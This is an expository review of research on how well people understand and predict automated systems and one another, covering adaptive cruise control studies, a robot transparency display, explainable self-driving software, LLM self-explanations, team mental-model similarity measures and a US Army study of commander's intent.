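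## Can supervisors predict the machine? Tests with driving automation and a ground robot

Asking a pilot what a drone will do next partly tests the pilot's mental model of the drone, but only for one moment in one mission. Researchers use other tests to learn what people believe about a machine in general, and they have tried many of them on drivers with adaptive cruise control. This system holds the speed the driver sets and slows down to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver has to know when to step in.

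### Statements, predictions and explanations

The easiest test to run is a list of true-or-false statements about what the system can do, scored against the manual or the engineers' answers. In a prediction test, researchers show people a situation and ask what the machine will do. In an explanation test, they show people something the machine has just done and ask why. Explanations are the hardest to score because the researchers must know the real reason, which they often can't find by watching the machine.

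Someone can do well on statements about a system and badly on predictions of its behaviour. Suppose a driver has read in the manual that the cruise control may not react to stationary vehicles. On a motorway, the van ahead changes lanes and reveals a car stopped at the end of a queue.

| Test | Question | Driver's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | True or false: the system may not react to stationary vehicles | True | True |
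| Prediction | The van moves over and a stopped car appears ahead. What will your car do? | Brake | Speed up |
| Explanation | Why did your car speed up? | It has a fault | It was following the van, and treated the lane as empty once the van had left |

The driver remembers the rule but doesn't recognise that it applies here, perhaps because the car has braked for the van all morning. Another driver might have seen the car do this before but be unable to state the rule.

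These beliefs affect what drivers do. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did not.

### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested whether experience corrects the beliefs drivers form from a bad description of the system. They chose 51 drivers from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the system, including its problems. Another read a description that left the problems out, and the third read one that added problems that never occurred.

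Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using an identical system. Each group's answers to a questionnaire about how the system worked formed a profile. One group had started with the correct description, so comparing its profile with another group's could indicate whether the other group understood the system correctly, as well as whether the two groups agreed.

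The other two groups' answers moved towards that group's. Drivers who had read nothing about the problems learned about them by experiencing them, and drivers who had read about non-existent problems tended to stop believing in them. Smaller differences may have remained undetected, since comparing two groups of 17 in a single session would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

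Trust did not converge in the same way. It rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, and also rose among those given the overstated description, who started lower. Among drivers given the idealised description, trust fell and did not recover, although their understanding of the system improved.

Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, adds a measure that doesn't rely on questions, which is how much participants worked on a visual task unrelated to driving during each drive. A driver who expects trouble should spend less time on the task. The correctly informed drivers worked on it less when the system was likely to have problems. Drivers with the idealised description cut back only after they had met a problem once. By the second drive, those with the overstated description were already less cautious about the problems that had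 not occurred.

The thesis describes this as a loss of situation awareness, but those drivers were right to relax, because the problems did not exist. On a real road, though, a driver can't tell a fault that doesn't exist from one that hasn't happened yet. In a follow-up by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with adaptive cruise control along the same route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours. But real limitations that the drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models.

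Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025), in *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, found the same with more capable automation. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot does all the driving in certain motorway conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. Twenty-nine people who had never used such a system answered a questionnaire before learning anything about it, again after a short video, and again after a drive on a German motorway. Their beliefs became more accurate at each step, but their knowledge was less complete after the drive than after the video, particularly about limitations they had not encountered.

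Longer experience can have a different effect. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) reports that new owners understood adaptive cruise control better after six months, mostly because they had learned more about its limitations. Six months of ordinary driving probably exposes people to more limitations than ten trips along one route. The owners were also new to the system, so they may have had less knowledge to forget. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect owners to understand rare faults, which most won't meet in six months. Beggiato's thesis recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of such limitations.

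### A robot that displays its reasons

People might also understand a machine better if it displayed more about itself. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested this for the US Army Research Laboratory with a simulated ground robot that travels with soldiers on foot. Forty-five students watched the robot's icon follow a fixed path through six scenarios.

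Fifteen students saw only the robot's current status, shown by four icons for its battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception, each coloured green, yellow or red. Another fifteen also saw zones on the map that could help or harm the robot, such as rough ground or an area of enemy shelling, which explained why its status changed. The last fifteen saw all of this, plus how certain each zone was and a forecast of the robot's status at the end of the route.

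The researchers asked eight questions about the situation, each of them 18 times. They also measured trust and workload.

| Measure | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources fell last? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is the least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
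| Average of these four questions | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Why did the resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust on the first scale, before and after | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
| Workload | 38 | 37 | 41 |

A combined test of the first four questions found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.014). Boyce and colleagues treat this as partial support for their prediction that awareness would increase with each addition to the display. The averages don't fit that prediction, because they are almost identical and the group with the most information has the lowest. A combined test can be significant just because different groups do well on different questions. Follow-up tests on each question found nothing significant, and Boyce and colleagues write in their abstract that the questions showed no significant differences.

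Displaying reasons seems to have made a large difference to students' answers about why resources fell. But students who saw only the status could not see the zones, so the correct answer for them was "I don't know". The researchers considered this unfair and excluded the question from the comparison, along with two others about the zones. The gap shows that people can report a reason when it is on the screen, which is much easier than working out the reason for something new.

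Adding the forecast made no detectable difference either (p = 0.978). But none of the eight questions was directly about the robot's next action or its condition at the end of the route. So the experiment did not test whether the forecast helped people predict the robot, which is the most obvious reason to display one.

On one scale, trust rose only among the students who saw the robot's reasons, and the change differed significantly between groups (p = 0.045). Comparisons between pairs of groups were not significant, and on another scale given before and after, the change did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.68). On a scale given only afterwards, both groups with extra information reported more trust than the status-only group. Workload did not differ significantly, but with 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more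 out of 100.

### Asking what a self-driving car would do

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) asked people for predictions, using a real car from Motional. The car's route-planning software is a neural network that even its engineers can't easily interpret. They modified the network to also classify each situation under familiar headings, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". A dashboard showed the safety driver the probability of each heading.

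On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The dashboard suggested that the software had detected a stopped vehicle, although none was there. Someone who blamed the cone would have predicted that the car would drive on without it, but when the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place. Both explanations fitted everything the car had done before the cone was removed, so only a question about a changed situation could distinguish between them.

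Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of this and two other incidents to 9 Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. They asked participants to choose between two reasons for the car's behaviour and predict what it would do if something changed. Participants watched again with the dashboard explanations and answered the same questions. This time, 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others were better at choosing the reason, and those who improved also tended to make better predictions.

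"Improved" here included becoming more confident in an answer that was already right. No group watched the recordings twice without the explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from a second viewing. The explanations also nearly gave away the correct reason.

A larger experiment included a comparison group. Ninety-nine people watched 12 clips from public roads in Las Vegas; 51 saw the explanations, while 48 saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip, they answered six two-choice SAGAT questions. Four were about what the software had detected, one about why the car had acted as it did, and one about what it would do if the situation changed.

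| Clips | Perception | Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising behaviour | +1.29 | +1.00 | +0.61 |
| Unsurprising behaviour | +0.09 | −0.51 | −0.14 |

The table shows how much better people scored with the explanations, in standard deviations. On predictions about surprising clips, the average person with explanations did better than about 73% of the comparison group. This is good evidence that the explanations helped, although the gain shrank as the questions moved from what the software detected to what the car would do.

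Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no harm when the car behaved normally, because none of the differences in those cases was significant after correction for multiple tests. But without the correction, the drop of 0.51 in explanation scores would have a p value of about 0.01. The explanations may well have made the car's normal behaviour, which makes up most driving, harder to understand.

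For safety reasons, a person drove the car in these clips while the software ran in the background. The researchers selected moments when the driving resembled what the software would do, so they could not check a prediction by letting the car carry on. The participants also watched the short clips at home, which is much less demanding than supervising a moving car.

### When explanations mainly raise confidence

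Explanations helped much less in an experiment with a language model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The volunteers then predicted the model's answer to an altered version of the question, with or without seeing its explanation of the original answer.

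With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions scored in each condition, chance could easily produce a gain of two percentage points. An explanation that makes supervisors much more confident but hardly more accurate could be worse than no explanation.

Accuracy depended far more on how the question had changed. Without explanations, people predicted 82% of the answers correctly when a word like "all" became "some", but only 36% when the change reversed an assumption behind the question. A prediction score therefore means little unless researchers report how they chose the situations, because most supervisors will look competent on a test made up of routine cases.

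### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

In one of the incidents on Motional's track, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, so anyone who predicted that it would stop was right. But the dashboard gave the cyclist a probability below 1%, and the safety driver gradually began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later discovered that the planning software received no information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit them. A separate emergency system had stopped the car each time.

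A driver who thought the software was steering around cyclists would have predicted correctly every time, despite having a dangerous mental model. The mistake would become visible only if the emergency system failed or had too little time to brake.

Accurate predictions from inaccurate models seem to be common. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) compared the rule that each of 1,250 participants used with the algorithm's true objective. Participants whose rule matched completely averaged 97.5% accuracy. But 8% of all participants predicted at least 80% of the behaviour correctly with a rule that matched poorly or not at all. Since only 133 people had a good match, at least two in five of those who reached 80% accuracy must have had a poor match or none.

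Researchers can make lucky predictions less likely by testing people in situations they have not seen. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learned how two simulated robots behave and then predicted their actions in new layouts. One robot uses less energy per move when it rides a skateboard, so fetching the board is worthwhile only if riding it saves more energy than fetching it uses. Someone who has only noticed that the robot usually fetches the board will be wrong when the board is too far away. Asking people for their reasons would catch some of the remaining lucky predictions.

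### Questions that teach and answers that change

Questionnaires can be intrusive too, since reading "The system may fail in heavy rain" makes a driver think about rain, even if the driver marks the statement false. The video in the Drive Pilot study improved participants' knowledge of some limitations that it did not explicitly cover. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth interpret this as participants applying what they had learned to related features, but they had already answered a questionnaire about the system, which could have prompted some of the same ideas.

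In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, anything drivers learned from answering the earlier questionnaires was no substitute for experience, since those given the idealised description became cautious only after they had met a problem. Researchers could measure this learning by giving some participants only the final questionnaire and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

The reference answers also depend on the exact machine. *Do I have it?*, a survey of 1,487 American car owners, checked what people believed about their cars against the manufacturers' data. All the cars had adaptive cruise control as standard, but 17.1% of owners thought theirs did not. A question about how the system handles bends would make no sense to those owners, and the right answer might differ between models.

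Software updates can change the right answer. If an update lets our drone's auto-router return to its old path after a storm, a pilot who had wrongly expected this becomes right without learning anything, and a well-trained colleague becomes wrong. Researchers need to record the software version with each score and recheck the reference answers after every update.

People may also be slow to adjust. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy in each task. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy only about half as much as the evidence justified. They also carried their estimates over between tasks, so someone who rated the assistant 10 points higher in one task started the next 3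 to 4 points higher. The experiment changed the task rather than the software, but supervisors who treat a software update the same way will keep relying on what they learned about the old version.

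## Comparing mental models between people: concept ratings and repertory grids

A prediction test compares one person's mental model with the machine. Crews also have to work together, so researchers often want to know whether two people understand the task in the same way. Explanations in people's own words are hard to compare. Relatedness ratings avoid this problem because everyone rates how closely each pair of concepts from the same list is linked. In a repertory grid, people name the differences they see among a set of items, then rate every item on those differences.

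### From ratings to a network

Suppose a drone's pilot and sensor operator each rate every pair of five concepts: storm, route, fuel, altitude and watch time (how long the drone can stay over the road junction). They rate each of the ten pairs from 1 (closely linked) to 7 (unrelated), so the ratings can be treated as distances.

An algorithm called Pathfinder then removes the weaker links. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) illustrates a version that keeps a direct link only if no path through other concepts is shorter. For example, the pilot puts storm and fuel 4 apart, storm and route 1 apart, and route and fuel 2 apart. The path through route has a length of 3, so Pathfinder removes the direct link between storm and fuel.

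| Pair | Pilot: direct | Pilot: shortest indirect path | Sensor operator: direct | Sensor operator: shortest indirect path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm and route | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Storm and fuel | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Storm and watch time | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Storm and altitude | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Route and fuel | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Route and watch time | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Route and altitude | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
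| Fuel and watch time | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Fuel and altitude | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Watch time and altitude | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The pilot's network keeps five links and the sensor operator's keeps six. Four appear in both: storm–route, storm–altitude, route–fuel and fuel–watch time. The similarity score is:

similarity = links in common ÷ (total links in both networks − links in common)

Here that is 4 ÷ (11 − 4), or 0.57. A score of 1 would mean the networks are identical, and 0 would mean they share no links.

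A score based on five concepts means little by itself. If you picked five of the ten possible links at random for one person and six for another, the two people would share at least four links about a quarter of the time. The score also depends on the method. Skipping the pruning and correlating the two sets of ratings directly gives only 0.29 for this crew. But the two methods tend to rank pairs of people similarly. When Lim and Klein applied both to 74 pairs of soldiers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88.

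There is some evidence that the ratings reflect expertise. In *Knowledge Acquisition in Distributed Mission Training*, fighter pilots rated all 210 pairs of 21 air-combat concepts. Before training, the more experienced pilots gave more consistent ratings, and their networks were more similar to those of an expert group.

### Similar models in a flight simulator

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner, 2000) tested whether similar mental models help a crew. Fifty-six pairs of students flew missions in a combat flight simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated pairs of concepts about the task and pairs about teamwork.

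Pairs with more similar mental models worked together better, and pairs that worked together better performed better. Once the analysis controlled for teamwork, similarity was no longer associated with performance. This fits the theory that people with similar models can anticipate each other's needs, which helps them coordinate. But the researchers did not assign the mental models, so more able or better motivated students may have scored higher on all three measures.

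The relationships were also weak. A later meta-analysis lists a single study of 56 teams scored with the same software, almost certainly this one, and reports average correlations of 0.17 with teamwork and 0.14 with performance. A study of 56 teams has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.37 or more.

### Does the method of elicitation matter?

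That meta-analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), pooled 23 studies covering 1,511 teams and compared the methods researchers had used to elicit mental models. "Team process" here means what members do to work together, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up. The correlations are corrected for measurement error.

| Method | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
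|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6 studies) | 0.23 (9 studies) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3 studies) | 0.31 (6 studies) |
| Questionnaires with rating scales | −0.05 (5 studies) | 0.39 (6 studies) |
| All studies | 0.22 (17 studies) | 0.33 (19 studies) |

Agreement on questionnaires had no overall relationship with team process, although results varied widely between studies. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus think this is because a questionnaire measures what people know but not how they connect it. Two crew members might both strongly agree that fuel and altitude matter, though only one sees a connection between the two. However, agreement predicted performance with every method, and the correlation was lowest for relatedness ratings.

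These differences are less certain than they appear. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that relatedness ratings (0.27) predict team process better than concept maps (0.17) because the confidence intervals don't overlap. But their interval for relatedness ratings runs from 0.27 to 0.27, which is impossible for a sample of 271 teams. They seem to have calculated it from the estimated variation between studies, which was zero, and left out sampling error. A rough calculation that includes sampling error gives intervals of about 0.16 to 0.38 for relatedness ratings and 0.05 to 0.29 for concept maps, which overlap a good deal. The studies also differed in their teams and tasks, so the method may not explain the differences. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against detailed comparisons between methods until more studies exist.

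### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Suppose the pilot and the sensor operator both believe that the drone will return to its old path after the storm, so they prepare for a right turn when the drone will actually turn left. Comparing their mental models would show complete agreement but would not reveal the error. To measure accuracy, a researcher needs a reference answer, such as a network built from experts' ratings.

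Lim and Klein measured agreement and accuracy in 71 combat teams of the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. Ten weeks after the teams formed, everyone rated 91 pairs of statements about tasks and equipment and another 91 about teamwork. Three army captains rated the same pairs, and the average of their ratings was the reference for accuracy. Three weeks later, assessors scored each team on six exercises, such as laying an ambush or evacuating injured comrades.

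| Subject of the ratings | Correlation of agreement with performance | Correlation of accuracy with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and equipment | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Teamwork | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Accuracy appears to matter more for tasks and equipment, but the difference between 0.29 and 0.42 could easily be due to chance. When Lim and Klein analyzed accuracy and agreement together and allowed for differences between battalions, agreement was the slightly stronger predictor.

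Agreement and accuracy are hard to separate because soldiers whose networks match the captains' must also resemble one another. In this study the two correlated at 0.57 for tasks and equipment. Lim and Klein expected agreement to help most when the shared model was accurate, but found no sign of this. Their teams were a poor test, because the average match with the captains was only 0.20, compared with 0.71 among the captains themselves, and few teams can have been far above 0.20.

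The average agreement within teams was also 0.20, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many links the networks had. Two random networks would score about 0.12 if each had 20 of the 91 possible links, and about 0.20 if each had 30. The soldiers' networks may therefore have been little more alike than random networks, although the scores correlated with performance, which suggests that they contained some real information.

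A team average can also hide members who see things differently. Lim and Klein publish every score for one team of eight soldiers, whose average similarity was 0.27. Two members averaged only 0.15 and 0.18 with their teammates, while the other six averaged 0.36 with one another. A trainer would want to talk to those two, who may be confused or may have understood something the others missed.

### When crew members need different models

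In the five-concept example, only the pilot links altitude with fuel, and only the sensor operator links altitude with watch time. Both may be right, because the pilot needs to know how altitude affects fuel consumption, while the sensor operator needs to know how long the camera can keep a useful view of the junction from a given altitude. Training them until their networks matched could waste time on knowledge that one of them never uses.

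*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus), a larger meta-analysis of 65 studies, compared shared knowledge with divided knowledge, in which members specialise and know who knows what. Shared knowledge correlated with performance at 0.30 when measured as agreement and 0.34 when measured as accuracy, while divided knowledge correlated at 0.44. In teams that do physical tasks under time pressure, such as military crews, the correlations were 0.25 for agreement and accuracy combined and 0.47 for divided knowledge.

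Some of this advantage may come from how researchers measured divided knowledge. One study asked team members three questions about whether they knew who knew what, and self-ratings like these tend to rise after a success. Divided knowledge kept its advantage when researchers used objective measures of performance (0.42 against 0.26), but teams can often tell how well they are doing, so success could still have raised their self-ratings.

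People with different training also tend to have different models. Gordon (2012), in *Level of Agreement in the Mental Models of Human Factors Practitioners and Systems Engineers*, asked members of both professions to break down the functions of two drone control systems. Each person's breakdown was closer to their own profession's average than to the other's, and the professions disagreed more about the more complex system.

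For a crew, it makes more sense to compare the pilot with expert pilots and the sensor operator with expert sensor operators. The researcher can then check how well the pilot and sensor operator agree on the concepts that both jobs involve, such as when the drone will arrive and how long it can stay.

### How the list of concepts can create agreement

Similarity scores depend on which concepts the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out altitude, the pilot's network has three links and the sensor operator's has four, with three in common. Their similarity rises from 0.57 to 0.75, because two of the three differences between the networks involved altitude.

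Adding an obvious concept can also raise the score, even though neither person's views have changed. Suppose the researcher keeps altitude and adds "weather forecast", which both people link closely to the storm and to nothing else. The networks now have five links in common out of a total of 13, so the similarity is 5 ÷ (13 − 5), or 0.63.

Lim and Klein reduced this risk by asking five other experts what makes such teams effective and drawing their statements from the answers. They acknowledge that they still chose the concepts, and that soldiers' models may differ in content as well as structure. A soldier who has never thought about the enemy's weapons will still rate a statement about them if it is on the form.

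The ratings also don't record why a person links two concepts. A pilot and a colleague can both rate storm and route as closely linked, even though the pilot thinks the drone will return to its old path and the colleague knows it won't. The ratings don't record what people want either. Both crew members link fuel with watch time, but they may disagree about which to sacrifice. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them to rank their priorities.

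### Letting people name the dimensions

The psychologist George Kelly proposed repertory grids in 1955 as part of a theory of personality. To build a grid, a researcher shows a person three items and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, the person might answer that cats and dogs make suitable pets. "Suitable as a pet" then becomes a dimension on which the person rates every item, usually from 1 to 5. The researcher presents new sets of three until the person can't think of any more dimensions.

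Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince, from the Dutch organisation TNO and two Australian institutions, used this method to study "meaningful human control", the principle that people should keep control over moral decisions, including the use of force, as weapons become more autonomous. Policymakers often invoke the principle, but professions understand it differently. Their paper, *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025), aimed to find out which ideas experts share.

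They interviewed twelve experts for two hours each: four in human factors, four in engineering and artificial intelligence, three in philosophy and one from the military. The experts compared eight systems:

- a car
- a remotely piloted Reaper drone
- a drone that seeks out and attacks radars
- a small drone that recognises a person's face and kills them
- a robot that follows written instructions
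- a robot that acts as a teammate
- a computer virus that attacks a particular machine
- a program that spreads propaganda on social media

The interviews produced 156 dimensions. The researchers grouped 111 into 17 common dimensions, found 26 that only one expert had mentioned, and set aside 19 because their meaning was unclear. The table lists some of the common dimensions. "Spread" is the average standard deviation of the ratings on the five-point scale, so a high figure means people who used the dimension rated the same systems differently.

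| Common dimension | Times mentioned | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high autonomy | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | 14 | 1.0 |
| Continuous control or "set and forget" | 12 | 0.7 |
| Virtual or physical | 11 | 0.6 |
| How easily people develop trust in it | 7 | 1.4 |
| How much situation awareness the human needs | 6 | 1.1 |
| Lethality | 4 | 0.5 |
| Part of the team or not | 3 | 2.1 |

No dimension came up in all twelve interviews. To measure overlap, van Diggelen and colleagues took each pair of experts and divided the number of dimensions both had used by the number either had used, which is the same calculation as the similarity score for networks. The average was 0.18. Two experts with ten dimensions each would get this score if they shared three.

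Experts who used the same dimension could still disagree about how it applied. The spread of 2.1 for team membership is close to 2.3, the highest possible for three ratings on this scale. A spread this large could also arise if one expert had reversed the ends of the scale. The researchers corrected the reversals they noticed, but reversals can be hard to identify. In one expert's published grid, driving a car and flying a Reaper are at the "low" end for situation awareness, while two weapons that nobody can control after launch are near the "high" end. The expert may have swapped the ends or meant something unusual by the term.

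The researchers also asked everyone to rate how morally acceptable each system was. On average, the propaganda program scored lowest and the face-recognising drone second lowest, but opinions varied widely. Some experts objected to the drone because its face recognition might be unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the drone that attacks radars. Some thought the two robots kept people closely involved in decisions, while others worried that people could give the robots overly broad instructions. With only eight systems, van Diggelen and colleagues did not try to calculate which dimensions explained the moral ratings.

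The experts probably disagreed less than the low overlap suggests. An expert who never mentioned lethality may still consider it important but not have thought of it when comparing the systems. The overlap also depends on how the researchers grouped the dimensions, since merging more of them would have increased it. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have grouped some in ways the experts did not intend. They add that twelve people are too few to generalise from, that any of them may hold unusual views for their field, and that no comparable study exists to show whether 0.18 is low.

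Repertory grids also take a lot of time, both to interview participants and to sort their answers by hand. The researchers suggest that later studies could start from an established vocabulary, such as their 17 common dimensions. This would make answers easier to compare, but it would bring back the risk that participants only appear to agree on concepts they did not choose.

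## Did subordinates understand the intent? A test with four US Army battalions

Two crew members can rate the links between fuel, weather and altitude the same way and still make different decisions when a plan fails. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested decisions directly. They had US Army commanders give subordinates a plan and its purpose. They then presented events that the plan did not cover, to see whether the subordinates would do what their commander wanted.

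The same problem arises wherever a distant supervisor works through people on the spot, whom Shattuck and Woods call local actors. The supervisor follows the whole operation but knows few local details, while a local actor knows the details of only a small part. Plans rarely cover everything that local actors encounter. Shattuck and Woods cite a study in which an expert system, a type of computer program, guided technicians through problems. The correct solution departed from the planned steps in 78% of cases.

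A local actor can go wrong by keeping to a plan that no longer fits or by changing it without knowing what the supervisor needs. The supervisors and local actors in the army study were all people, so the study measured how well officers understood one another and did not test a machine's understanding.

### What a statement of intent contains

American commanders write their intent into their orders. The army defines this intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state (quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command*, 2022). It should let subordinates achieve the desired results without further orders, even if the operation doesn't go as planned. Shattuck and Woods report that commanders also learn to include a method.

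Suppose a commander orders a drone crew to watch a road junction. The purpose is to warn troops farther along the road if a convoy approaches, and the desired end state is for the troops to have 20 minutes to prepare. If a storm hides the junction, a crew that knows this can look for another place to watch for the convoy. A method such as "circle the junction at 18,000 feet" would not help the crew choose one.

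### Two surprises for sixteen company commanders

Four active-duty battalions took part in the study Shattuck reports in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*: two armour battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one ground cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they explained to the battalion commander.

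The battalion commanders knew the study was about intent, so they had a reason to write their statements carefully. The company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the intent statement contained enough information to guide the response in both cases.

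Each battalion commander read the reports first and said how the company commanders should respond. The company commanders then read them and thought aloud on video as they decided what to do. The battalion commander then watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched the expected one. Former battalion commanders also watched and commented, but their opinions did not determine the score.

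Having the battalion commanders answer first was sensible, because a commander who had already heard a subordinate's plan might have decided that it was what they had wanted all along.

### Seventeen matches or eleven?

The 16 company commanders had two reports each, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them (53%).

Shattuck and Woods then discounted six of the 17 matches. In three, the company commanders stayed where they were, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because they had misinterpreted the information. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34%.

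| Episodes | Did the commander judge it a match? | Was the decision the same? | Did the reasoning fit the intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Yes | Yes | Apparently |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | The commander thought so |
| 15 | No | No | Not scored |

The battalion commanders approved of 17 responses, but only 14 involved the decision they had wanted. Of those 14, only 11 seem to have been based on an understanding of the intent. A researcher could report any of these three figures as how often subordinates understood the intent.

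The difference matters for predicting what a subordinate will do next time. Suppose the drone crew's commander would respond to the storm by moving the drone to a bridge that the convoy must cross. One crew sends its drone there because the convoy must cross the bridge. Another sends its drone there because the bridge is the nearest place with clear weather. A third sends its drone to a tunnel on the same road, where it would give the troops just as much warning. A score based on action would credit the first two crews and fail the third, although the crew that only wanted clear weather is the one likely to abandon the convoy's route in the next storm.

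A commander can approve of a crew that made this mistake, because a commander who learns only where the drones went has no reason to object to either crew at the bridge. In *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent*, Whitworth and Hone (2007) nevertheless proposed to rely on approval. A commander would read the orders written two or three levels down and mark a line between "minimally" and "totally" to show how well they conveyed the intent. This is quick, and the commander knows best what the intent was. But it tests the wording of orders, and a subordinate can repeat the right words without being able to apply them when the plan fails.

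### How much can 32 episodes show?

The 11 matches in 32 episodes give a rough 95% interval of 20% to 52% for the match rate. This assumes the 32 results are independent, but each company commander answered twice, and each battalion commander judged eight responses to a single statement of intent. One badly written statement or one strict judge could therefore affect a quarter of the data. If results from the same battalion had a correlation of only 0.1, the interval would widen to about 17% to 57%.

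The study also had no comparison group of company commanders who received the same orders without the statement of intent, so it can't show how much the statement helped, if at all. Some decisions would match anyway, since officers in such a situation have only a few sensible options. If there were three options and everyone picked at random, the company commanders would choose the battalion commander's option about a third of the time, and about one study in seven would produce 14 or more identical decisions by chance. The officers' reasoning on the recordings makes it unlikely that they were all guessing.

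Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commander did not match more often either. Their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. This is surprising if people learn what a superior wants by working for them, but sixteen people are too few to show whether time together helps. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.65 or more.

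### What the recordings revealed

The company commanders who matched first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to procedures and to the battalion commander's statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

Those who did not match generally never mentioned the statement. That may be why they failed, although someone who has absorbed a commander's purpose might act on it without quoting the document. They also made several other kinds of mistake:

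- One decided to move his company when there was too little time, so the enemy would have hit its flank on the way.
- A few would not act until they had more information.
- Some had been told what enemy units were doing but did not take it into account.
- Some kept to their assigned mission even when a major event nearby threatened the battalion's larger goals.

Several of these have little to do with intent. The officer who misjudged the time may have known exactly what his commander wanted but had a poor mental model of how fast a company can move. An officer who overlooked what the enemy was doing had poor situation awareness. Explaining the commander's purpose further would not have corrected either mistake. Researchers could separate these causes by asking each officer, before the decision, what is happening, what each option would lead to, and what the battalion commander most wants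 to achieve.

Shattuck also found that some battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms, and gives "delay" as an example of a word that could lead a subordinate to a wrong decision. Shattuck and Woods suggest that supervisors check understanding by asking subordinates how the intent would apply in hypothetical situations.

### Is intent a single answer or a boundary?

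The battalion commanders compared each response with the one they had in mind. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, a review of research on how armies give orders, objects that this test is narrower than asking whether the response fit the commander's intent. A commander's purpose usually allows several solutions, as with the bridge and the tunnel, so some of the 15 mismatches may have been acceptable.

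On Stewart's view, the three decisions that differed from the commander's but won approval should probably count as successes. Including them raises the total from 11 to 14, and any acceptable responses among the 15 would raise it further. The total is unlikely to get near 29, because some of those 15 officers ignored the intent or stuck to a failed plan. Still, 34% is better read as the share who reached the commander's own solution for apparently sound reasons than as the share who understood the intent.

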